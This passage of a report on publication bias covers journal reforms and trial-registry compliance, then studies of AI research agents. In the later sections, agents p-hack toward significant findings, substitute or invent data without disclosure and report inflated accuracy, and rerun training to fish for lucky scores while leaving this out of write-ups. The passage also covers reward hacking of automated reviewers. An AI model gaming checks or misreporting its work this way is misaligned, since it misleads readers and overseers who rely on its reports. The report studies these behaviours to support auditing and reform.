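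The 2014 share of significant tests in the working papers, 44%, was lower than the share in the same field's journals before the statement and about the same as the journals' share afterwards. One would expect this if journals had been removing null results and then stopped. But authors never sent many of the working papers to these five journals, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

### Null papers that change journals

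Authors can also respond to a promise by sending the same papers to different journals. Suppose ten null papers on health insurance would have gone to general economics journals, but their authors now send them to the health journals. The health journals' share of significant results falls, even though economists publish no more null results overall.

Blanco-Perez and Brodeur acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They left health economics papers out of the *Journal of Public Economics* sample, which kept displaced papers from distorting the comparison but also meant that it could not reveal displacement. The working papers are somewhat reassuring, since null results became more common in them before any journal had accepted or rejected them. Settling the question would require tracking all the null papers in the field, including those published elsewhere or not at all.

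Even displacement would show that authors believed their choice of journal affected a null paper's chances, because they would not move the paper otherwise. Most researchers believe this, and displacement would not show whether they are right.

### Review without results

A stronger reform keeps the results from reviewers and editors. In 2014 *Comparative Political Studies* invited such submissions for a special issue. Authors could submit either a plan for a study they had not yet run or a finished paper with every mention of the results removed. The journal would publish whatever it accepted, provided the authors carried out the study as described. *Journal Editors and "Results-Free" Research* (Ansell and Samuels, 2016) called the special issue the first attempt in political science to publish articles from research designs alone.

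In *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (2016), Findley, Jensen and colleagues report that they received 19 submissions as guest editors. They rejected eight without review, an author withdrew one, and ten went to reviewers. Three were accepted. One of these, a laboratory experiment in the United Arab Emirates, found no evidence that images of an authoritarian ruler increase support for the regime, and the journal published it.

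Only 37% of invited reviewers declined, compared with the journal's usual 47%, and the editors thought the reports they received were better than average. With no results to discuss, reviewers concentrated on the theory and on whether the design could test it.

But reviewers still repeatedly asked whether a null result would advance the debate, and for many of the rejected papers and one of the accepted ones, they thought it would not. Some found the theory so implausible that disproving it would teach nobody anything. In other cases, they thought the experiment was too far removed from the theory, so a null result would reflect badly only on the experiment. Some reviewers admitted that the exercise made them notice how much they normally relied on strong findings.

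Reviewers who cannot see a study's result cannot let it affect their judgement, as they can in ordinary editorial selection. They can still favour studies that seem likely to succeed, or whose failure would be informative. This preference affects which questions researchers get to test, but not whether the answer is published once a study is accepted.

Accepted papers can also lose null results during ordinary review. Findley and colleagues mention that a prominent journal had recently invited one of them to revise a paper and encouraged removing its null results. If the author had complied, anyone comparing the published article with the original data would probably have blamed the author for the omission.

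Some authors adapted to the new rules by listing so many hypotheses that at least one was likely to succeed, but reviewers noticed and objected. Nearly all the submissions were experiments and the rest were statistical studies, with no qualitative case studies or histories. The guest editors disagreed about the longer-term effects. Some welcomed a steady accumulation of modest tests, while others feared that authors would avoid ambitious theories because a null result would be harder to defend in advance.

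The pilot produced one null paper out of three, which is too small a sample to estimate how common null results would be under such a system, and it had no comparison group. Reviewers could not select papers by their results, and at the same time authors with an accepted plan had a strong reason to write up whatever they found, so a rise in published null results could not be attributed to either change alone.

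Authors also choose where to submit, and a researcher with a finished null study gains more from hiding the result than one with a striking positive finding. Findley and colleagues expected that reviewers might come to assume that any paper without results had weak ones. This did not affect the pilot's publications, because all three accepted papers were submitted before their authors knew the results, but it could affect a permanent scheme that allowed finished studies.

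Similar schemes have since spread. According to *Reporting all results efficiently* (Laitin, Miguel and colleagues, 2021), more than 200 journals have reviewed papers without results or accepted studies before their authors collected the data. The paper also reports that null results are more common in articles accepted in advance than in the ordinary literature. Some of that difference may arise because researchers choose this route for hypotheses they doubt.

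### A legal duty to post trial results

Other reforms bypass journals. A 2007 US law requires the people responsible for certain clinical trials to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within 12 months of the last measurement of the main outcome. The law covers most drug and medical device trials with a link to the United States, but not the earliest safety trials. According to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, trials of surgical techniques or talking therapies are usually exempt, and sponsors of some other trials can get a delay of up to two years.

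Sponsors must fill in a standard form with the primary and secondary outcomes and any harms to patients, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The National Library of Medicine checks the quality of each entry, but nobody decides whether the result is interesting enough to publish. Publishing a journal article instead does not satisfy the law. An article can play down a disappointing main outcome, as articles on 11 of the antidepressant trials did, while the form has a place for every planned outcome.

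Many sponsors do not comply. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) reported that no results had been submitted for 29.6% of the studies that were past their deadline and very likely subject to the reporting requirement. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

No journal can have rejected these missing registry entries, so sponsors are withholding the results for reasons other than a low chance of acceptance, such as commercial interest, neglect or lack of staff. This is some of the clearest evidence that results can go missing without editors playing any part.

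The 29.6% figure does not show how strongly sponsors select on results. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable findings, but the figure does not distinguish positive trials from null ones, and nobody can classify results they have not seen. Some of the missing results may also be public elsewhere. In July 2026 the regulatory news service RAPS reported on a study of 76 completed trials that companies had run after a drug's approval. Results from 67 were public, but only 58 were on ClinicalTrials.gov.

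Weak enforcement may explain much of the non-compliance. The FDA can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day if they ignore a formal notice, but by July 2026 its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed only eight such notices and no fines. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the most recent letters went to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October. The campaign group UAEM found that the few earlier notices had mostly worked, which suggests that many sponsors could have reported their results all along.

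Because compliance is uneven, comparing trials with and without posted results would partly compare conscientious sponsors with careless ones. The law is also a weak test of how journals treat null results, because a null trial can appear in the registry without ever becoming an article.

### Short reports for every study

Social scientists have no comparable legal duty. Laitin and colleagues examined 3,845 projects in the American Economic Association's trial registry whose planned end dates had passed by August 2021. Only 10.9% had reported results in the registry. Many more probably had results elsewhere, as Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found for similar trials, so the low figure mostly shows that researchers rarely update their entries.

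Laitin and colleagues propose that researchers post a brief summary of the result for every hypothesis they registered, whether or not they write a paper. Ethics committees would approve a study only if it had a plan for posting these summaries. Funders would ask applicants whether they had reported all the results of earlier grants, and journals could take complete reporting into account when deciding on a paper. The scheme would be voluntary at first, in the hope that each discipline would come to expect it.

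These reports would take authors much less work than an article, which should help with studies that researchers drop for lack of time. Laitin and colleagues also want authors to say why they think a null result occurred, for example because the sample was too small, something went wrong in the field, or the theory was mistaken. These explanations would provide information about withheld studies that is missing from submission records, though authors would be judging their own work.

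While the scheme remained voluntary, researchers could still choose which null results to report. If it became compulsory, it would release the results whatever editors thought of them, but nobody would learn whether journals would accept full papers on the same studies unless some researchers wrote and submitted them.

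## What AI research agents leave out of their papers

Human investigators most often give lack of time as their reason for not publishing. That should hardly affect a research agent, which can write up a null result in minutes. But an agent can also run hundreds of analyses in an afternoon, which gives it many more results to choose from. Its choices are easier to study than a human author's, because agents leave logs of what they tried and researchers can rerun the same agent on different data.

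An agent's paper can mislead in several ways. The agent may deliberately pick a result because it looks good, knowing that this inflates the evidence. It may follow poor statistical practice, such as reporting the best of many results without allowing for the number it tried, with no sign that it meant to mislead. Or it may claim more than its results support. Evidence of one fault is often not evidence of the others. For example, the finished paper rarely reveals the agent's motive, though a record of its reasoning may.

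### Choosing experiments by their test scores

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, which plan machine learning experiments, run them and write the paper. Researchers usually split their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training data, compare versions on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version will handle new cases. Trying many versions on the test data and reporting only the best one inflates the score.

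Both systems use a language model to pick the most promising of their experiments. To find out whether test scores influenced that choice, Luo and colleagues gave each system an invented task it could not have seen before, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. From each of 20 projects, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the best experiment on training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices from both versions.

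| Experiment chosen (200 choices per column) | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the test scores reversed, The AI Scientist-v2 chose the experiment with the highest score about half the time, although it had never chosen that experiment before. Only the scores had changed, so they must have caused the change in its choices. When the hypothesis is that a new method improves accuracy, preferring high test scores also means preferring positive results.

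The experiment shows poor statistical practice, but it can't show intent. The developers built the selection step and let it see the test scores, which they could hide from it. The reversed sets were also rather strange, because a model that does well on validation data and badly on test data may contain a bug. A careful researcher might hesitate to choose it too. That hesitation could more easily explain why the systems abandoned the best candidate than why The AI Scientist-v2 so often preferred the worst.

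Other choices depended less on the results. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one measure came out lower. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether it was the higher or the lower of the two. When the order was switched, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs and only the more flattering one in the other three. Omissions that depend on the order of the instructions lose information, but they don't systematically favour positive results.

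The AI Scientist-v2 also favoured easy datasets when it could see earlier methods' scores on them. Datasets from the easiest of five levels made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the scores. It made these choices before running experiments, so they are not author selection as defined here, though they would still raise the share of successful results.

More seriously, agents sometimes failed to disclose that they had replaced their data. In another test, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that no sound method should score much above 80% or 70%. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 replaced the data provided with a subset or with data it had made up, and four of those runs reported accuracy between 97% and 100%. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the change. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two of its 20 runs and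 disclosed neither case. The log for one of them recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason. An agent that replaces data for convenience can therefore report a false success without trying to pick good results.

### What an auditor can find in the logs

Luo and colleagues next tested whether another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such faults. It judged 200 projects for each of four faults, and half of the projects had the fault in question. For selection by test performance, its accuracy was 53.5%, close to chance, when it had only the paper, and 70% when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, the share of real cases it detected rose from 32% to 67%, while its false alarm rate hardly changed (from 25% to 27%). Across all four faults, accuracy rose from 51% to 74%.

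Even with the logs, the auditor missed a third of the cases. If the fault were rare, most of its flags would also be false alarms. For example, if one paper in ten had the fault, only about 22% of the flagged papers would have it. Luo and colleagues planted some of the other faults by hand, and newer models may be better auditors, so the exact figures will not apply to every journal. But the logs helped the auditor a lot, which supports their recommendation that journals require logs and code with any paper an agent has written. Few human authors could supply anything comparable. The TESS archive comes close, but it records what researchers measured and not which analyses they tried.

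### The operator's choice of manuscripts

People decide which of an agent's papers to send to a journal. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team submitted three of its system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. That manuscript reported a null result. The system's hypothesis was that discouraging abrupt changes in a network's internal representations would help the network handle new combinations of familiar elements, but accuracy did not improve significantly and sometimes fell.

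The system produced about 40 ideas, and the team chose three that fit the workshop and were likely to be interesting. The system then ran each idea several times from different random starting points, and each run produced a complete manuscript. The team read the manuscripts and submitted the one it judged best for each idea, based on coherence and scientific quality. If there had been five runs per idea, for example, the team would have held back 12 of 15 manuscripts.

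Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could get at least one paper through review, and for that purpose the selection does no harm. But it means that one acceptance in three submissions is not the system's success rate. A study of the agent alone would also miss the selection, because the agent controlled whether a result was written up and the operators controlled whether it was submitted. If operators submit only positive papers, there will be publication bias even if the agent writes up every result.

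In this case the operators had no reason to prefer positive results. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited negative results and unexpected findings, and the team had put that theme into the system's instructions. The reviewers praised the paper for explaining clearly why the method had not worked. The acceptance shows that an agent can write a publishable null paper for a venue that invites negative results. It is weak evidence of what the same agent and operators would do with a null result at an ordinary conference.

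The team's own check of the code also found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. According to Yamada and colleagues' summary, the reviewers mainly criticised the motivation for the method and the narrow range of models and tasks. As one would expect from Luo's findings with the auditor, the reviewers apparently missed the overlap, which could undermine the paper's results.

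### Agents given data with no effect

Social scientists increasingly use coding agents, which can open data files, write analysis programs and run them. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested whether such agents p-hack in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme, each with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome, so every statistically significant effect was a false positive.

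The agent's instructions were to report one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. It was invited to explore the data, but it also had to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

| Agent | Share of datasets with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

If there were no real effect, testing one outcome chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Testing all 18 measurements once and reporting the best would give one about 60% of the time if the measurements were independent. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, but the agents could run many more than 18 tests by varying which participants they included and which characteristics they adjusted for. When Sol, Sonnet and Opus led with a significant finding, they typically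 reported running more than 300 tests. If Opus searched as widely in the other datasets, it must have passed over significant results in many of them.

The analyses themselves were sound. Luna's finished programs gave false positives 4% to 6% of the time, about as often as they should, when Gunsilius and colleagues ran them on new data with no effect. The error came from choosing an analysis after seeing its result. In a separate experiment with real data, two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound. A journal reviewer who checked only the reported analysis would also find little to object to.

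The false positives also occurred when the data came from real rather than simulated studies. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published economics studies and either shuffled the real treatment among participants or added an imaginary one. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of these 102 datasets.

The operator's request is partly responsible for this selection. An agent asked for a compelling finding has some reason to look for one, and these rates do not apply to an agent given a single hypothesis and a fixed analysis. The operator can also select among the agent's manuscripts afterwards.

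### Rerunning the author

Gunsilius and colleagues developed a way to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. They take the analysis it reported and run it on many random subsamples of the data. They sort the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as low as the original and those where it is higher. Then they restart the agent on each subsample and record whether it chooses the same analysis again. If it ignores the results, it should do so equally often in both groups. The correction is

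corrected p-value = reported p-value × (rate of choosing the analysis when it looks favourable ÷ overall rate of choosing it)

They applied this to data from a well-known 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, collected before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked Luna for the most statistically compelling result, and it reported that the increase had added about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). Luna chose this analysis again in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. The first rate is 1.72 times the overall rate, so the corrected p-value is 0.043. In the simulated trials with no effect, the typical ratio was about 19, and the correction cut the share of false positives from 98% to 5%.

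No one can do this with human authors, because they would remember the first dataset. However, when the imaginary programme did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, and the corrected test only 49%. Selection by an agent therefore makes real effects harder to establish, even for a reader who knows how to correct for it.

The reruns detect selection but cannot show whether it was deliberate or careless. Logs sometimes help, but an agent's description of its own conduct can be as unreliable as an investigator's answer to a questionnaire. In another experiment, Luna analysed survey data for a pro-immigration think tank that wanted to lead with its most compelling finding. Luna called its extra analyses a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate", which was support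 for helping the unemployed. The reruns showed that it was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result looked favourable.

### Refusals and buried warnings

On the minimum wage task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead declined to lead with the most compelling result, because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the ...". In the reruns, its choice of analysis did not depend detectably on the p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues still found no significant selection when they disguised the data, which makes it less likely that Sonnet behaved well because it recognised a famous dataset, though it named the original study in 19% of its logs. Yet the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so an agent's refusal on one task is a poor guide to its conduct on another.

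Newer agents also seem harder to steer with political opinions. When Gunsilius and colleagues told an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to adopt an anti-immigration outlook, 13 of 18 runs found that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare. With a pro-immigration outlook, 9 of 19 found a significant increase. No run with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna produced a significant result that matched the assigned outlook. Luna did not follow the political instruction but still searched for significance when the operator wanted something compelling.

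An operator's wishes can also change an agent's conclusion without changing its analysis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined the two separately in 20 independent runs of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on a question about immigration. Telling the agents to confirm the hypothesis had little effect on Codex, but it substantially changed Claude Code's verdicts while changing its estimates much less. This is overstatement rather than p-hacking, and comparing only the agents' estimates would not reveal it.

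In the simulated trials, agents often warned readers about their own searches. Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, and Luna adjusted 58%. But they never returned the adjusted p-value as the headline finding. Depending on the agent, only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave the adjusted figure in their opening, and 31% to 85% of the openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding. Readers would often have to go past the opening to learn that the evidence was weak, much as readers of political science abstracts seldom learn about null results.

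The adjustments were also erratic. In one run on the minimum wage data, Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In 200 other runs, on versions of the data with the treatment shuffled, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252. An agent that counts only the tests it ran leaves out those it would have run if the data had looked different, so its adjustment would be unreliable even if the paper reported it prominently.

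### Reruns that the write-ups left out

The clearest sign of deliberate selection comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After allowing for the extra time it took, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable's method achieved no real improvement.

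Both models reported better results than these. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefited from the luckiest ones. If scores on identical runs typically differ from their average by one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above it, even if the method does nothing. Transcripts show that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

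Owen and Bye do not conclude that the models meant to deceive, since confusion or incoherent behaviour could also explain what they did. Still, a model that states that a step will inflate its score, takes the step and then omits it from the write-up has done more than make a statistical error. Luo's experiment could not have shown this behaviour, because it recorded only which candidate a system chose. The Epoch test is weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is, because it involved two models on a single task.

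The write-ups also overstated how novel the methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail, although these contributed little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the models had drawn on in their reasoning. Owen and Bye found that the statements were not directly untrue, so they had to compare the write-ups with the experiments and transcripts to expose the problem, because checking each sentence for accuracy would have missed it.

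Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did something similar. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of that method and did not mention its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented as its main innovation a change that had contributed little to its score.

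## Reviewers' scores as the reward for an AI research agent

Human authors who withhold null results because they expect rejection are guessing what reviewers want, often from rumour and a few decisions on their own papers. An AI research agent may not need to guess, because its developers can train it on reviewers' scores, use reviews to guide its revisions, or keep the version whose papers score best. If reviewers prefer positive results, each of these methods can lead the agent, as author, to select for them before submission.

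### How CycleResearcher learns from an automated reviewer

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, trained a language model of that name to write machine learning papers that score well with a second model, CycleReviewer. Both began by imitating people. CycleReviewer learned from human reviews of about 4,200 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, and CycleResearcher from about 12,700 papers, nearly all from major conferences that had accepted them. The training on scores then went as follows:

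1. CycleResearcher received the reference list of a recent paper and wrote three new papers based on it.
2. CycleReviewer simulated several reviewers, who scored each paper from 1 to 10, and averaged their scores.
3. The paper with the highest average became the "winner" and the one with the lowest the "loser".
4. Training made CycleResearcher more likely to write papers like the winner and less likely to write papers like the loser.
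5. The updated model wrote new papers, and the process began again.

In step 4, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × (A_winner − A_loser) − γ) − λ × log P(winner)

A is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each word fragment of a paper, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β, γ and λ are constants. The first term pushes the winner's A above the loser's, and the second keeps the text from becoming repetitive. CycleReviewer's scores determine which paper wins but do not appear in the formula, so the size of the gap between two papers' scores has no effect.

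To save time during this training, Weng and colleagues had CycleResearcher make up results instead of running experiments, so positive results were no harder to produce than null ones. If CycleReviewer gave positive papers higher scores, training would have taught CycleResearcher to invent positive results. The published scores don't show whether this happened. The model may have invented mostly positive results even before the scoring began, because it had been trained on accepted papers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that publication bias reaches AI science systems in general through their training data.

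Training on scores raised the average score for the smallest version of CycleResearcher from 5.12 to 5.36. By comparison, CycleReviewer gave human preprints 5.24 and accepted papers 5.69. Choosing among finished papers raised the score much more, to 7.02 when Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers and kept the best.

Three human experts gave papers chosen this way an average of 4.8, less than the 5.5 that ICLR's reviewers gave submissions in 2024. The experts may have been stricter than CycleReviewer. They gave 3.6 to papers by The AI Scientist (the predecessor of The AI Scientist-v2), while CycleReviewer gave 4.3 to a sample of that system's papers. But a difference in strictness of about 0.7 points would explain only a third of the 2.2-point gap between the experts' and CycleReviewer's scores for CycleResearcher's papers. Much of the rest probably arose because picking the best of 100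 papers by CycleReviewer's score partly favoured papers that happened to suit CycleReviewer.

Weng and colleagues warn of "reward hacking", in which the writing model exploits weaknesses in the reviewing model without improving the research. One obvious danger is that the writing model will make up results. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an adversarial test in which automated reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers reporting experiments that never took place.

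### Revision and ranking by score

Newer systems run real experiments and use reviews without training on them. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave an agent 30 papers submitted to ICLR, 25 of which had been rejected. Over five rounds, the agent changed the code, ran new experiments and rewrote each paper. It used human reviews in the first round and reviews from an automated reviewer in the rest.

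The automated reviewer gave the original papers 5.37 on average and the best revision of each 6.53. A second automated reviewer, whose comments the agent never saw, gave 5.50 and 6.15, a gain a little over half as large. Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved, and the agent resolved 128 of 150 criticisms of how the research was carried out, such as missing comparisons. But taking the best of five revisions also raises the score through luck. If scores for five equally good versions typically differed from their average by 0.3 points, the best would be about 0.35 points above it.

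The guiding reviewer read the current manuscript and related literature, but not the agent's earlier drafts or its record of experiments, so it could not tell whether a favourable comparison was the only one the agent had run or the best of twenty. Each extra experiment a reviewer requests also gives the agent more results to choose from. The system in *APRES* (2026), which repeatedly rewrites a paper and keeps the highest-scoring version, avoids part of this problem because its instructions forbid it to change the experimental results. It could still make a null result less prominent.

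Developers can also select for reviewers' preferences by comparing systems. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, used an automated reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist with different language models and amounts of computing. The automated reviewer agreed with ICLR's decisions in 2025 about as often overall as human reviewers agreed with each other in an experiment at another conference. However, it accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with a corresponding 17% for the human reviewers. A developer who keeps the version to which this reviewer gives the highest scores may therefore be choosing one that is good at getting weak papers accepted.

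### Ten tests of an effect that does not exist

A hypothetical agent whose reward is its reviewers' scores can run ten independent tests of an effect that is actually zero. Each test has a 5% chance of a positive result, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reviewers give a positive paper 6 points and a null paper 5.

If the agent chooses one test in advance and reports it whatever the result, it scores 5.05 points on average. If it runs all ten tests and reports the best as though it were the only one, it scores 5.40. Training on these scores would favour the second policy, although that policy makes false findings eight times as common.

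Reviewers could remove this advantage by giving both kinds of paper 5 points. Requiring the agent to disclose all ten tests could also remove it, if reviewers allowed for them. Those reviewers would count a result as positive only if its p-value was below 0.005, to keep the overall chance of a false positive near 5%.

| Reviewers | Agent's other tests | Score for one fixed test | Score for the best of ten |
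|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer positive results | Hidden | 5.05 | 5.40 |
| Prefer positive results | Disclosed | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Have no preference | Hidden | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Have no preference | Disclosed | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Searching for a positive result raises the agent's reward only when reviewers prefer positive results and the agent can hide its other tests. Either condition still does some harm on its own. If reviewers prefer positive results but see every test, the agent gains nothing by searching. But a journal that publishes only papers with 6 points will print the 5% that are false positives and reject the rest, so the bias comes entirely from editorial selection. If reviewers have no preference but the agent can hide tests, training gives it no reason to select results. It may do so anyway because it learned to from published papers or because its operator asked for something compelling,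 and readers then could not correct the result.

Disclosing all ten tests doesn't help if reviewers read about them but score only the headline result. They would still give the best of the ten an average score of 5.40.

The example also shows that null results can disappear before submission because of how reviewers score papers. Suppose the agent reports one result from each set of ten tests and hides the rest, and a journal accepts 30% of positive papers and 20% of null ones. Each set contains 0.5 positive results and 9.5 null ones on average. The agent reports a positive result from 40% of the sets and a null result from each of the others, so a positive result has about an 80% chance of reaching the journal and a null one about 6%. On the log scale, the agent's selection accounts for 86% of the gap in publication rates between positive and null results, and the journal's accounts for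 14%. But if the agent searches for positive results only because reviewers' scores reward them, reviewers with no such preference would eliminate both parts of the gap. The scores an agent received in training are on record, whereas researchers have to infer what human authors expected of reviewers.

### How the scoring rule changes what goes missing

Developers also decide which papers count towards the reward. The table applies three rules to 100 tasks in which no real effect exists.

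| Rule | What the agent does | Papers that count | Positive | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task must end in a paper | Reports one fixed test | 100 | 5% | 5.05 |
| Every task must end in a paper | Reports the best of ten tests | 100 | 40% | 5.40 |
| Only submitted papers count | Reports one fixed test, withholds null papers | 5 | 100% | 6.00 |
| Only the best paper in each batch of ten counts | Reports one fixed test, submits everything | 10 | 40% | 5.40 |

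When every task must end in a paper, the agent cannot leave a whole study unreported, so selection happens among the results within each paper. Someone who followed the 100 tasks as an inception cohort would find no missing studies, even if the agent had left 900 of its 1,000 tests out of the papers.

If the reward is the average score of submitted papers, an agent can raise it by withholding null papers, even if it reports each study honestly. Using the total score would remove that incentive, because submitting all 100 papers would earn 505 points and submitting only the five positive ones would earn 30. But the agent could then raise its reward by splitting its work into more papers. Publishing its ten tests as ten separate papers would earn 50.5 points for a task that would otherwise earn at most 6. Every null result would still be submitted, but reviewers would have ten times as many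 papers to read.

When only the best paper counts, whoever chooses it introduces the bias. The agent in the last row reports honestly and submits everything, but the chosen papers are as misleading as if it had hidden nine tests in each. CycleResearcher's score rose from 5.36 to 7.02 through this kind of selection.

The same problem affects comparisons between systems. *PaperClaw* (2026) reports an automated judge's scores for several research systems, mostly based on the example papers on each system's GitHub page. Developers presumably display papers they like. The choice of papers can change a system's score substantially, since one of PaperClaw's completed papers scored 7.0, while a draft without measured results scored 3.0.

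### What agents can learn that human authors have to guess

Submitting a paper takes an agent so little effort that, by Senn's formula, null papers are nearly always worth submitting, unless they lower the agent's average score or use up a limited number of submissions. An agent can also learn reviewers' preferences more accurately than human authors, who may misjudge them, as some TESS researchers probably did. The agent learns from actual scores and can pick up preferences too small for an author to notice. Suppose two papers are equally good, but each score varies by about one point for unrelated reasons. If the reviewer prefers positive results by a full point, the positive paper will win 76% of comparisons, but if the preference is only a tenth of a point, it will win 53%. An author couldn't detect the smaller preference from a few rejections, but an agent trained on thousands of comparisons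 might.

However, only the papers that the agent writes are scored during training. If all three of CycleResearcher's drafts report positive results, comparing them cannot show how CycleReviewer would have scored a null one, just as human authors never learn what would have happened to the papers they withheld. An agent first trained to imitate a literature of mostly positive results could therefore keep avoiding null results even with a fair reviewer. Developers could prevent this by making the agent write up some null results during training.

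The agent also learns the preferences of its training reviewer, which may differ from a journal's. Developers often build automated reviewers to agree with people. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the organisers of a conference for AI-written papers adjusted the instructions to three AI reviewers until their scores correlated as closely as possible with human scores from ICLR. If the human scores favour positive results, AI reviewers adjusted this way will tend to favour them too. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that reviewers trained on a mostly positive literature may also be bad at recognising flawed work, and proposes an experiment to test this.

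*When AI reviews science* (2026) tested how AI reviewers respond to wording by giving them cautious, neutral and bold versions of the same manuscripts. Two AI reviewers scored the cautious versions 0.39 points lower on average, while the neutral and bold versions scored about the same as the originals. In simulations, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers overrated papers written by language models and undervalued critical work by people. Authors often need cautious language to report a null result or admit to a search, so agents could learn to hide both, even from reviewers who didn't mind null results themselves. To measure a preference for positive results directly, researchers would need to give automated reviewers two versions of one study with different results, as Emerson and colleagues did with surgeons.

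Reviewers can adapt to authors too. Liu and colleagues model a field in which authors write either to get accepted or to explore, and reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. Low-effort papers written for acceptance increase reviewers' workload, which makes superficial reviewing more attractive, which in turn makes such papers more rewarding to write. Under some conditions the field can settle into either careful or superficial practice, depending on where it starts. A temporary intervention, such as a period of careful audits, could then have a lasting effect. The model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, but automated reviewing is already common enough for the question to matter, since a detection company flagged 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated.

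### Run logs and a price for extra tests

Disclosure works in the ten-test example because reviewers know how many tests the agent ran. In practice, they would need a complete log to know this. Luo and colleagues found that such logs help auditors. The computing system should write the log, because an agent that compiles its own could leave runs out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about scores in general and recommends checks that the agent cannot write itself, such as executable tests and measurements on data it has not seen.

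Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reviews studies that found readers mark down text more when AI wrote it than when AI only edited it. An author who expects this penalty has a reason to understate the agent's role and withhold the log that would reveal it.

With a reliable log, developers could subtract points from the agent's reward for each test it runs. After a null result in the example, one more test has a 5% chance of adding a point, so it is worth 0.05 points on average. With any larger penalty, further searching would lose the agent points on average. The penalty would also discourage useful checks, unless developers exempted those that the agent had promised in advance to report.

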